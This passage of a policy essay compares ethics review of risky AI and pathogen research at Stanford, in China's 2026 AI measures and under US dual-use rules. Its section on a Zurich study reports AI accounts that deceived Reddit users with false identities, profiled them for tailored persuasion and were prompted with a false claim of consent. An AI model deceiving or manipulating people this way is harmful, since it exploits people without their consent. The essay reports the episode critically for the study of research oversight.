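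Research on resilience can be practical. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by a Swiss university and the Zurich Insurance Group, which found that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so that one failure could spread across whole industries. A firm cannot easily discover such shared weaknesses by testing only its own system. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable or resilient a country is, using indicators like those that researchers already apply to other hazards. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates would at least give funders a basis for deciding how much to spend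 on resilience.

It is hard to tell whether resilience is the *most* neglected defence, because nobody seems to have added up the spending. The figures from Strauss and colleagues fit the claim, but they are counts of papers and stop in early 2025. Funding has started to shift since then, and the OpenAI Foundation now lists AI resilience among its three initial priority programmes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which favours resilience over restrictions on what companies may release, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Private buyers are unlikely to make up the difference, since much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, therefore argues for developing protective technologies even if they may not be profitable right away.

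A harder problem comes from Kapoor and colleagues' own premise that people and organizations change slowly, which limits how fast AI transforms society. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies would have to carry out most resilience measures, and they are slow to change, while an attacker with a capable model needs no procurement process. If slow adoption holds back defenders more than attackers, resilience will arrive late, and delaying the dangerous capability becomes more valuable.

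*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as a complement to controls on capabilities, which seems the sounder position. Blanchette and Vaast (2026), in *Cyber attacks?*, likewise favour combining slower gains in capability with better anticipation of what AI systems will do. For a funder, this means spending most of the money on defences and resilience, where a wrong guess usually wastes only a grant, and refusing only the few projects whose danger is plain from the proposal. Of these tools, only refusal helps against a weapon that has no affordable defence, because even generous spending would not protect against it.

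## University review of AI projects before they start

A funder can refuse a plainly dangerous project only if someone checks the proposal for danger. Universities already review some proposals for ethical problems. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve most studies of people before researchers collect any data. But most AI projects never go to an IRB, and when one does, the board has to ignore much of what Bostrom would want it to consider.

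### What an IRB may consider

The ethical principles behind IRB review come from the Belmont Report of 1979. A US national commission wrote it in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The boards follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation that protects "human subjects", the people researchers study directly. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that many IRBs, including Stanford's, see nothing to review when a project studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. A team could, without asking any committee, train a model on public data to predict which chemicals are poisonous.

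Even when a project does involve people, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This rule is in section 46.111(a)(2) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which East Carolina University reprints in its IRB guidance. The Justice Department's version has the same sentence because federal departments share the text, known as the Common Rule.

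The exclusion of long-range effects is one-sided. Under the same paragraph, a board weighs risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce, so it may count a useful discovery in a study's favour but not a harmful use of that discovery against it. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, a US association for people who oversee research ethics, asked whether this framework is still adequate now that AI makes downstream harm so prominent. She noted that the oversight of dangerous biology is already an exception. A reader replied that boards could get round the exclusion by treating the importance of harmful knowledge as negative, but this is hard to reconcile with the sentence about long-range effects.

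The same reader gave a decent reason for the exclusion. The reader had learned at a PRIM&R meeting that some IRB staff would regard research that supports gun control as harmful. A board free to weigh consequences could block findings its members dislike. Any wider review has to guard against this, which is easier if reviewers ask researchers to reduce specific risks and don't rule on whether a conclusion would be welcome.

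### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford's attempt to fill the gap began with an email. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked about a rejected grant application that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects and not with risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, recalls in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the comment rattled around in his brain until he turned it into a procedure. The Ethics and Society Review started in 2020, with these steps:

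1. Researchers attach a statement of one to several pages to their grant application. They describe the risks to the society the project is aimed at, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
2. The funder, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), judges scientific merit as usual and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund.
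3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a complementary background. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The whole panel, whose members have come from departments as far apart as anthropology and medicine, meets to discuss the hardest cases.
4. Proposals of low concern go through with comments. The other teams must reply, usually with more specific commitments, and the exchange goes on by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied or concludes that no acceptable plan exists.
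5. The panel sends the funder a recommendation. HAI keeps the final decision but releases no money until the process is complete.

The founders added the second half of the statement after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. They chose to use grant money because a university has few other ways to influence AI researchers. Checklists and drop-in advice reach only people who already care, and the ethics statements that some conferences require come after the researchers have made every important decision.

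One team in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop non-invasive ways to sense stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology, but promised little beyond taking privacy seriously. The panel sent the statement back. The team replied by explaining how it would protect its own data, but did not address what might happen once a company sold the product. After more discussion, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted. The promise has some value because other engineers will read those papers, but a company that commercializes the sensor is free to ignore it.

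### What the first year showed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and that three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

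The evaluation consisted of a survey, interviews and an analysis of the documents. Leaders of 23 of the 35 seed projects answered the survey, and 16 researchers from 15 projects gave interviews. All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed straight away would do so only if they had to. About 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, but with so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 37% to 77%.

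The effect looked more modest in the interviews, where only four of the 16 researchers could name something concrete that they had changed. One, an engineer working on sensors in buildings, was thinking of making privacy the main research question. Six others were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect, and the last had already collected the data that the panel was asking about. Much of the effect seems to have come from writing the statement. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

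Two members of the research team sorted the concerns in the 35 seed proposals by theme. These were the commonest:

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, meaning use of the results for harm | 10 | 8 |
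| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

For 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel raised at least one issue that the researchers had missed. This is the study's strongest result because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the process. But nobody checked how many of these issues would have led to harm.

The rest of the evaluation measures reflection and satisfaction. It had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few of them had chosen this grant programme because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A stronger test would give some teams the panel's comments and others only the blank form, then ask outsiders who don't know which teams received comments to judge the final designs. Even that would test only plans, and we would learn years later, if at all, whether an abusive employer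 had ended up using the stress sensor.

The panel could also be lenient about misuse. One team was building models to interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and warned that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. The team thought it was adding little risk, since such states could already collect the data they needed. Panel members objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it and that the team was relying on an assumption, but they approved the proposal without asking the team to respond.

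### Stanford's advice to the National Science Foundation

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The agency had asked for views on research ethics, and the signatories, who include the scheme's founders, advise it to add questions about harm to the forms it already uses. Applicants must submit a "Broader Impacts" statement on how their work could benefit society, and they could describe possible harms there too. Adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel may take less time than running a separate process.

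Some of the advice comes from experience of running the scheme. Researchers without training in ethics need a template with pointed questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what happens if the tool malfunctions. Reviewers do better when they consider a technology in the setting where people will use it, because a privacy problem in a hospital differs from one in a school. The review also has to be compulsory, because otherwise only motivated researchers will take part.

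Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Concern about misuse seems to have become more common. In the first year, the researchers raised dual use in 10 of 35 proposals and the panel raised it in 8, so it came up in at most 18 proposals (51%). But the labels later changed, which may account for some of the rise.

The case most relevant to a vulnerable world is a project to build an algorithm that predicts the toxicity of new chemicals. While filling in the template, the researchers realized that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted them to do more because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate,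 and voluntarily returned to the panel. The Stanford group then started work on a framework for limiting the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB would probably never have seen the project. Because of the review, the researchers noticed the danger before they had built anything, but neither they nor the panel had a ready solution.

In June 2026 Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page still described the review as a condition of grants from participating programmes, but it listed the panel for 2021–22. The latest public operating figures appear to be from 2024. The review was always going to be difficult to expand, and David Magnus, one of the founders, said early on that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40.

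### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Stanford's panel deals with harms that ordinary ethics committees leave out. But the University of Zurich got into trouble in 2025 over an experiment on people who had not agreed to it, which is something ethics committees exist to prevent.

In April 2024 the researchers applied to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The application covered four studies, one of which would use chatbots in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. A university spokesperson says in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee found that study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully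 with the platform's rules.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model read each target's old posts and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers' prompt falsely told this second model that the users had given informed consent.

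Nobody had told the users, the forum's volunteer moderators or Reddit about the experiment. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers knowingly broke the ban. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they argue that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify disobeying the rules. Their AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing minds. Knowing how persuasive AI can be is useful for defence as well as attack. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That method was available, though it isn't a full substitute because it can't show whether the person who wrote the post would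 have changed their mind.

The committee had given sensible advice, and full compliance with the rules would have stopped the experiment, because the moderators say they would have refused permission. But the committee could only advise. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases and on the human body. For other research, the University of Zurich offers its own voluntary review, partly because funders and publishers often ask for one, according to its *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018). Zurich isn't unusual. Review by LMU Munich's social science committee is also voluntary, according to its *Instructions on submitting an application* (2024), whereas China has made ethics committees compulsory.

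The design also changed after the review. In their announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*), the moderators accuse the researchers of switching from the values-based arguments in the approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the committee. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study.

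A better committee might not have caught everything. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have checked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether another method could answer the question, whether the knowledge justified waiving consent, and whether participants would be told the truth afterwards and could withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse.

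The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish. The committee promised a stricter process and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Reddit threatened legal action, and the responsible data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

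The faculty's written rules have changed less than the promise suggests. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), which the faculty issued to guide applicants five months after the scandal, still allows group applications valid for up to four years. Researchers need to apply again only if a change of plan turns a "no" on the faculty's checklist into a "yes", and they decide whether it does. The guidance contains nothing about asking online communities first. Under the university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the person responsible for a study still decides whether to apply. The committee may well be stricter in practice, but another team could still change its design in the same way.

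### Reviewing a project more than once

A single review at the start suits AI research badly, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it. *Looking before we leap*, a study of research ethics committees by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, recommends reviewing risky projects at several stages. The study drew on earlier literature and on workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers. It found the role and scope of most university and company committees insufficient for AI, partly because they traditionally review only research on human subjects. Microsoft's research ethics programme is one exception, and has considered effects on communities and societies since 2013.

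*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that, in research generally, approval in advance has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that committees should also review what a project actually did. In Zurich, a second review after the first hundred comments would have revealed the false identities while most of the experiment was still to come. Good times to review a model-training project again are when the first test results arrive, when the data or purpose changes, and when people outside the team get access.

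Reviewers who check a project repeatedly need to be able to impose a sanction at each stage. Stanford has the most leverage before it pays out the grant. The review's founders planned to ask for a short update with each annual grant report, but AI projects can change a lot in a year, and a team that has already spent the money has less reason to listen. Paying in instalments, as the UK's Alignment Project does, would give reviewers some leverage later on. None of this binds researchers who find funding elsewhere, a point the review's founders make in response to worries about academic freedom.

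### Boards that build up precedents

Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas want expert boards to go beyond single projects and decide how strictly the law should treat each kind of AI (abstract of *A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI*, 2026). They would keep the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act, but boards would classify systems case by case instead of relying on the Act's fixed lists of what belongs in each tier. Earlier decisions would guide later ones, much as in a court. The boards would also protect more people than an IRB does, including a system's users, third parties it acts on and whole populations affected by a large deployment.

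Their main argument is a comparison with medicine. Twentieth-century regulators couldn't list the dangers of future drugs and experiments either, so they relied on expert boards with general principles, and these boards coped with unforeseen inventions such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The comparison is fairly convincing for everyday harms. Bias comes up in most of the projects Stanford reviews, so a board would soon have dozens of similar cases and could see how earlier decisions turned out. Precedents might also make boards more consistent, though Stanford had not yet tested this when it reported on its first year.

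Catastrophic risk is different, because a board can't learn from a series of catastrophes. Its record would consist almost entirely of approvals that led to no disaster and, like humanity's own safe record, would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If a board has approved n similar and independent projects without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster per project is below about 3/n. For 160 projects, roughly the number Stanford had reviewed by 2024, that limit is 1.9%. The board would need about 30,000 harmless projects in a row to lower the limit to one in 10,000, and its members would probably come to see such work as routine long before then.

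Precedents about AI also go out of date quickly. If a board decided in 2024 that a language model was too weak to help a poisoner, that decision would be a poor guide to later models. Zurich's 2018 policy already asks faculties to publish anonymized cases where possible, with the project leader's consent. That is a useful start for ordinary ethics cases, but publishing the most serious ones could be an information hazard. A detailed account of why a board refused a project on toxic chemicals, for example, might help someone who wants to cause harm.

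The proposal could still be useful for severe risks if precedents determined how a board reviews a project, not whether it approves it. After the toxicity case, for example, a board could require every team with a similar tool to bring in a chemical weapons expert and to agree on who gets access before training begins. Near misses could count as precedents too. The most important rule would be to look harder at any project unlike those the board has seen, because a busy board will be tempted to approve it when no earlier decision stands in the way.

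## China's compulsory ethics committees

In China, a university or company team whose AI research might raise ethical risks must first get approval from an ethics committee. The University of Zurich's committee, by contrast, could only advise, because review there was voluntary. China's requirement comes from trial measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies adopted on 20 March 2026 and published on 2 April. The notice reprinted in gmt8press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* lists all ten, including the ministries of education, science and health, the central bank and the internet regulator.

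On paper, China's requirement is far stronger than Stanford's condition on grant money. Whether it would help prevent a catastrophe depends on what the committees have to ask and whether they can refuse their own employer.

### From the 2022 opinions to rules for AI

In 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions that set the general direction for strengthening the governance of science ethics. The opinions also called for a national society for science ethics, according to *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*, a report by Wen and Fan (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The society opened in Shanghai in November 2026.

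China's general rules on ethics review came into force in December 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The rules cover research on people and animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment or public order. The 2026 measures adapt this system to AI but leave many details to the 2023 rules.

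### What a committee reviews

The measures apply to AI research and development inside China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full English translation. Researchers first assess their own project using a method their committee has written, and the project leader applies for review if it may pose any of these risks. As with Zurich's checklist, a weakness is that a leader who sees no risk has no reason to apply. But in China, starting a covered project without approval is a violation.

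Universities, research institutes, medical bodies and companies are responsible for managing the ethics review of their AI work. The article on committees refers back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only where research touches ethically sensitive areas, so Geopolitechs seems to go too far in concluding that every institution must set one up. An institution without a suitable committee can hire a service centre, a professional review body that a province or central department sets up and supervises. Researchers without an institution must use a service centre.

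A committee has at least seven members, some of them from outside the institution. The members must between them know AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five have to attend a meeting, and two thirds of those present must support a decision, so two members can block an approval at a meeting of five. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

Applicants submit a project plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to respect research ethics and integrity. The plan covers the funding, the workings of the algorithms, the sources of data, the testing methods and the expected users. The risk assessment comes with arrangements for monitoring and emergencies. The committee then concentrates on six matters:

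- Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has guarded against discrimination and exploitation by algorithm.
- Control: whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, and whether users can step in.
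- Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and tries to make it explainable.
- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data well enough.

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, reject it or send it back for changes, though complex cases can take longer. If an application is sent back, the team must change the project and the committee then reviews it again, according to the Chinese text reprinted in full in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", which omits the second review. Applicants who object to a decision have three working days to appeal, and if their grounds are good, the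 committee must decide again within seven.

Two committee members can handle a simplified review when the risks are no greater than those of daily life, when an approved plan changes only slightly, or when they are following up on a project that has had no major changes. Together they can approve a project, but if they disagree, have doubts or want to reject it, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

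After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee reviews the project again, normally within 12 months. This is close to the repeated review that the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, and the committee has the power to suspend or stop the work.

The measures contain no fines of their own, and authorities punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The 2023 rules name the main offences, which include forging documents, obstructing a review and going beyond what the committee approved. The last would probably have covered the Zurich team's switch to personalized arguments. Institutions investigate their own staff first, but the authority above them investigates if the suspect is the institution itself or its head.

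### What the departments changed after the draft

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is a translation of the August 2025 draft, which differs from the final text in several important ways.

| Subject | August 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to form a committee | Institutions with "the necessary prerequisites" | Institutions that the 2023 rules already oblige to have one |
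| Applicant's risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
| Service centres | No ban on one centre handling both reviews of a project | One centre may not do both |
| Privacy | No separate criterion | A criterion of its own |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on scientific progress | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

Most of these changes make the system stricter, but the most important one for a vulnerable world, the change to the risk assessment, makes it less strict. Under the draft, the Stanford team whose algorithm predicted which chemicals are toxic would have had to consider that a poisoner might use the tool. The final text would let the team describe only the risks of the expected application, such as the algorithm missing a harmful chemical, and leave out poisoners. A committee can still raise misuse when it weighs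 risks against benefits, but nothing on the form prompts anyone to do so.

### The second review by outside experts

Three kinds of work need a second review after the committee has approved them:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilize people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

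They were the last three entries on a list of seven in the 2023 rules, where the others concerned biology and brain implants.

If a private company wants to build software that runs a chemical plant with little supervision, its own ethics committee first reviews the project, which takes up to 30 days. The company then applies to the province, which assembles a panel of at least five respected specialists in the field, along with experts in subjects such as ethics and law. State-owned enterprises under the central government apply to a central department instead. Nobody from the company's committee may sit on the panel. The panel has another 30 days to report, and two thirds of its members must agree. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. If the project goes ahead, follow-up checks normally take place at least every six months.

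Review by outside experts is a useful check on a committee that wants to please its employer. However, under the 2023 rules, the committee decides whether a project belongs on the list, so a lenient committee can keep the experts from seeing a doubtful case. The expert panel also concentrates on whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. It has to take account of the needs of technological development in China, which seems to encourage experts to be lenient with projects the state considers important.

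China requires providers of some AI services, such as those that recommend content or generate text and images, to file details of their algorithms with the authorities or obtain approval. If the authorities already check compliance with ethical requirements during that process, the project may skip the second review. Geopolitechs says companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures contain no such requirement.

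The exemption avoids duplicated work, which is probably sensible for an ordinary app. But companies usually file for services offered to the public, so officials may look at a system only after it has been built. If a filing replaces the panel's review, outside experts lose their chance to question the project while it is still a plan. A company that built a powerful model only for its own staff might have nothing to file, in which case it could not use the exemption.

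### How much this would help in a vulnerable world

The measures fill two of the gaps in university review. They cover companies, which do much of the most advanced AI work, and they apply before anyone releases a product. They also apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company should be at less of a disadvantage against careless domestic rivals. They are best suited to accidental harms (Bostrom's Type-0), because the committee has to ask whether people can control the system and what happens in an emergency.

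They offer much less protection against Type-1 dangers, where a technology makes mass destruction easy. None of the six criteria covers whether the results would lower the skill an attacker needs, and the list for the second review omits models that design pathogens and models that find weaknesses in software. Such a model might need that review if it also made autonomous decisions in a dangerous setting, but the reason would be its autonomy, not the help it could give an attacker. The departments can change the list at any time, so they could add these models.

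One of the three entries on the list concerns public opinion. AI that can persuade millions of people is a reasonable concern, and an experiment like Zurich's would probably have needed both reviews in China. But the wording applies equally well to a tool for mass deception and a tool for organizing a peaceful protest. CSET's introduction to the draft describes its purpose as protecting both human life and the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee that interprets "public order" in this sense could stop a project for being politically unwelcome and still be following the rules.

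Mixing political and safety aims also makes the committees less useful for safety. A reviewer who spends the meeting on whether a chatbot might say something subversive has less time to consider whether it could help someone make a poison. Foreign governments may also find it harder to treat Chinese approvals as evidence that a system is safe if they can't tell whether the committee was concerned with safety or politics.

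Independence is the other weak point. Institutions must ensure that their committees can work independently, but they also provide the staff, offices and money. The 2023 rules require some outside members without saying how many. A committee set up this way seems very unlikely to reject a model on which its company's future depends. Stanford's panel was also internal, but its members didn't stand to lose their jobs if a project failed.

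The measures do little about international competition because they bind nobody abroad. China's proposed export controls on AI are separate and would govern what leaves the country. It is also unclear how far the measures apply to military research. A committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, helped issue the 2023 rules, but no military body signed the AI measures.

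### Evidence of compliance since April 2026

No public figures appear to exist on how many AI committees there are, how many projects they have refused or whether anyone has been punished. The best place to look for evidence is a pilot scheme that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the plan. Each participating province nominated one or two cities. Provincial authorities were to carry out at least three expert reviews during the pilot and use what they learned to update the high-risk list. The ministry also wanted more than five technical standards and a database of risk cases. The database could give committees something like the precedents that Llopis and his co-authors want for review boards.

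In August the ministry said it was organizing reviews in several cities, but Jiang (2026), in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, reported no numbers. The cities' final reports were not due until the pilot ended, so the lack of results in early December is not evidence of failure. The ministry promised successful regions publicity and funding, which gives local officials a reason to report how many reviews took place and say little about bad ones, so the reports will need careful reading.

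Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) also mentions discrimination by algorithms and emotional dependence on AI in the official case for the pilot. These harms are real but far less severe than the devastation Bostrom has in mind, which suggests that preventing such devastation is not the pilot's main priority.

Two Chinese scholars have described problems that could turn the reviews into paperwork. Jiang Xiaojuan, of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that science ethics has principles but lacks concrete standards for measuring whether anyone meets them (Liu, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, finds that committees vary widely in their ability to review research, and warns researchers against complying only in form (Zhang, 2026, *AI与伦理*). He was discussing medicine, where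 ethics committees are an established part of research, so new committees in AI companies are unlikely to find reviewing easier.

The science ministry has started to supply some of the missing detail. Its guidelines for research on intelligent robots came out on 30 November and are summarized in 中国宁波网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). Under these guidelines, developers should make sure people can pause or shut down a robot. If the robot keeps learning and adapting its behaviour, they should also define which decisions it may make alone and which a person must confirm. A committee can check a design against requirements like these much more easily than against a general demand for "controllability".

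Institutions must report on their committees' 2026 work by 31 March 2027, so more evidence should exist by then. They must also register every approved project on the high-risk list. But these records go to a government platform, and the measures require the departments to share the information with one another, not to publish it.

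## What the oversight of dangerous biology teaches

China's committees are not required to ask whether a project's results would make an attack easier. In biology, funders and universities have asked that question for years about dual-use research, meaning research whose results could be used to do harm. Their record is much longer than any in AI, but not very encouraging. The US government has issued five sets of rules since 2012, and the latest set was still not fully working in late 2026.

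### From Asilomar to the funding pause

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines the next year, and local biosafety committees still apply updated versions of them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the current guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards.

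Asilomar is a limited model for AI, though people often suggest it. The field it covered was small and relied mostly on public money, so researchers could wait for one another. The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting focused on accidents (Bostrom's Type-0) and offered little on misuse.

Misuse became the main worry in 2011, when teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. A US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details, but it changed its mind after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in full in 2012. Researchers in the field had voluntarily stopped such work and resumed only in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The board had become involved only after the experiments were over and other scientists had heard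 about the results, so the only decision left was how much to publish.

In March 2012 the United States Government (2012) introduced regular reviews of federally funded work with an initial list of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, and officials had to decide which projects it covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an ad hoc NIH group in 2016 that debated whether proposed work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, then let it proceed without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and this account is its interpretation of the emails it obtained.

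### Three reviews in five years

The framework that replaced the pause in 2017 required agencies to refer a proposal to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. By January 2023 the department had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

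Either the pathogen research that calls for special review is very rare, or the agencies were missing a lot of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Department of Health and Human Services' framework for overseeing this research in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). GAO found the standard for referring proposals so open to interpretation that the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. It recommended defining the standard's phrase "reasonably anticipated" and telling the public who reviews proposals and how, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

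A case at Boston University in 2022 showed how unclear it was which experiments needed permission. Scientists there altered the Covid virus and tested it on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The altered strain proved less lethal than the original, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), so the alarming headlines were wrong. But the disagreement about whether permission was necessary should have come up before the experiments.

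Secrecy has outlasted the vague standard. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens. The report also found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that experts did not broadly agree on its direct practical benefits. Reviewers therefore have to weigh a disputed benefit against a risk that nobody can measure well. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the reviews have prevented an outbreak, and outsiders can't judge whether the decisions are consistent unless they are published.

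### The procedure of May 2024

The United States Government (2024) tried to fix the referral problem with a single procedure for two categories of work. Category 1 combined a list of agents with nine experimental outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It applied if someone could misuse the results with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work expected to produce or use an especially dangerous pandemic pathogen, including an extinct one. The procedure ran as follows:

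1. The lead researcher compares the planned work with the lists and tells the funding agency if it may fall into either category.
2. The agency judges scientific merit first. It asks for a risk review only if it is considering paying for the project, much as Stanford's funder does.
3. A review body at the researcher's institution, with at least five members, confirms or corrects the researcher's assessment. Members with a stake in the project step aside.
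4. If the work is in scope, the review body and the researcher weigh its risks against its benefits. Within 90 days they send the agency a risk mitigation plan, which covers both the experiments and how the team will communicate the results.
5. The agency decides, if possible within another 90 days. For Category 2, a panel from the parent department advises it, and the panel's officials may not report to the head of the office that would pay. The panel has to be satisfied that no safer method would answer the question equally well.
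6. The experiments start only after approval, and the researcher reports on them once or twice a year. If unexpected results bring other work into scope, the researcher stops and goes back to the review body.

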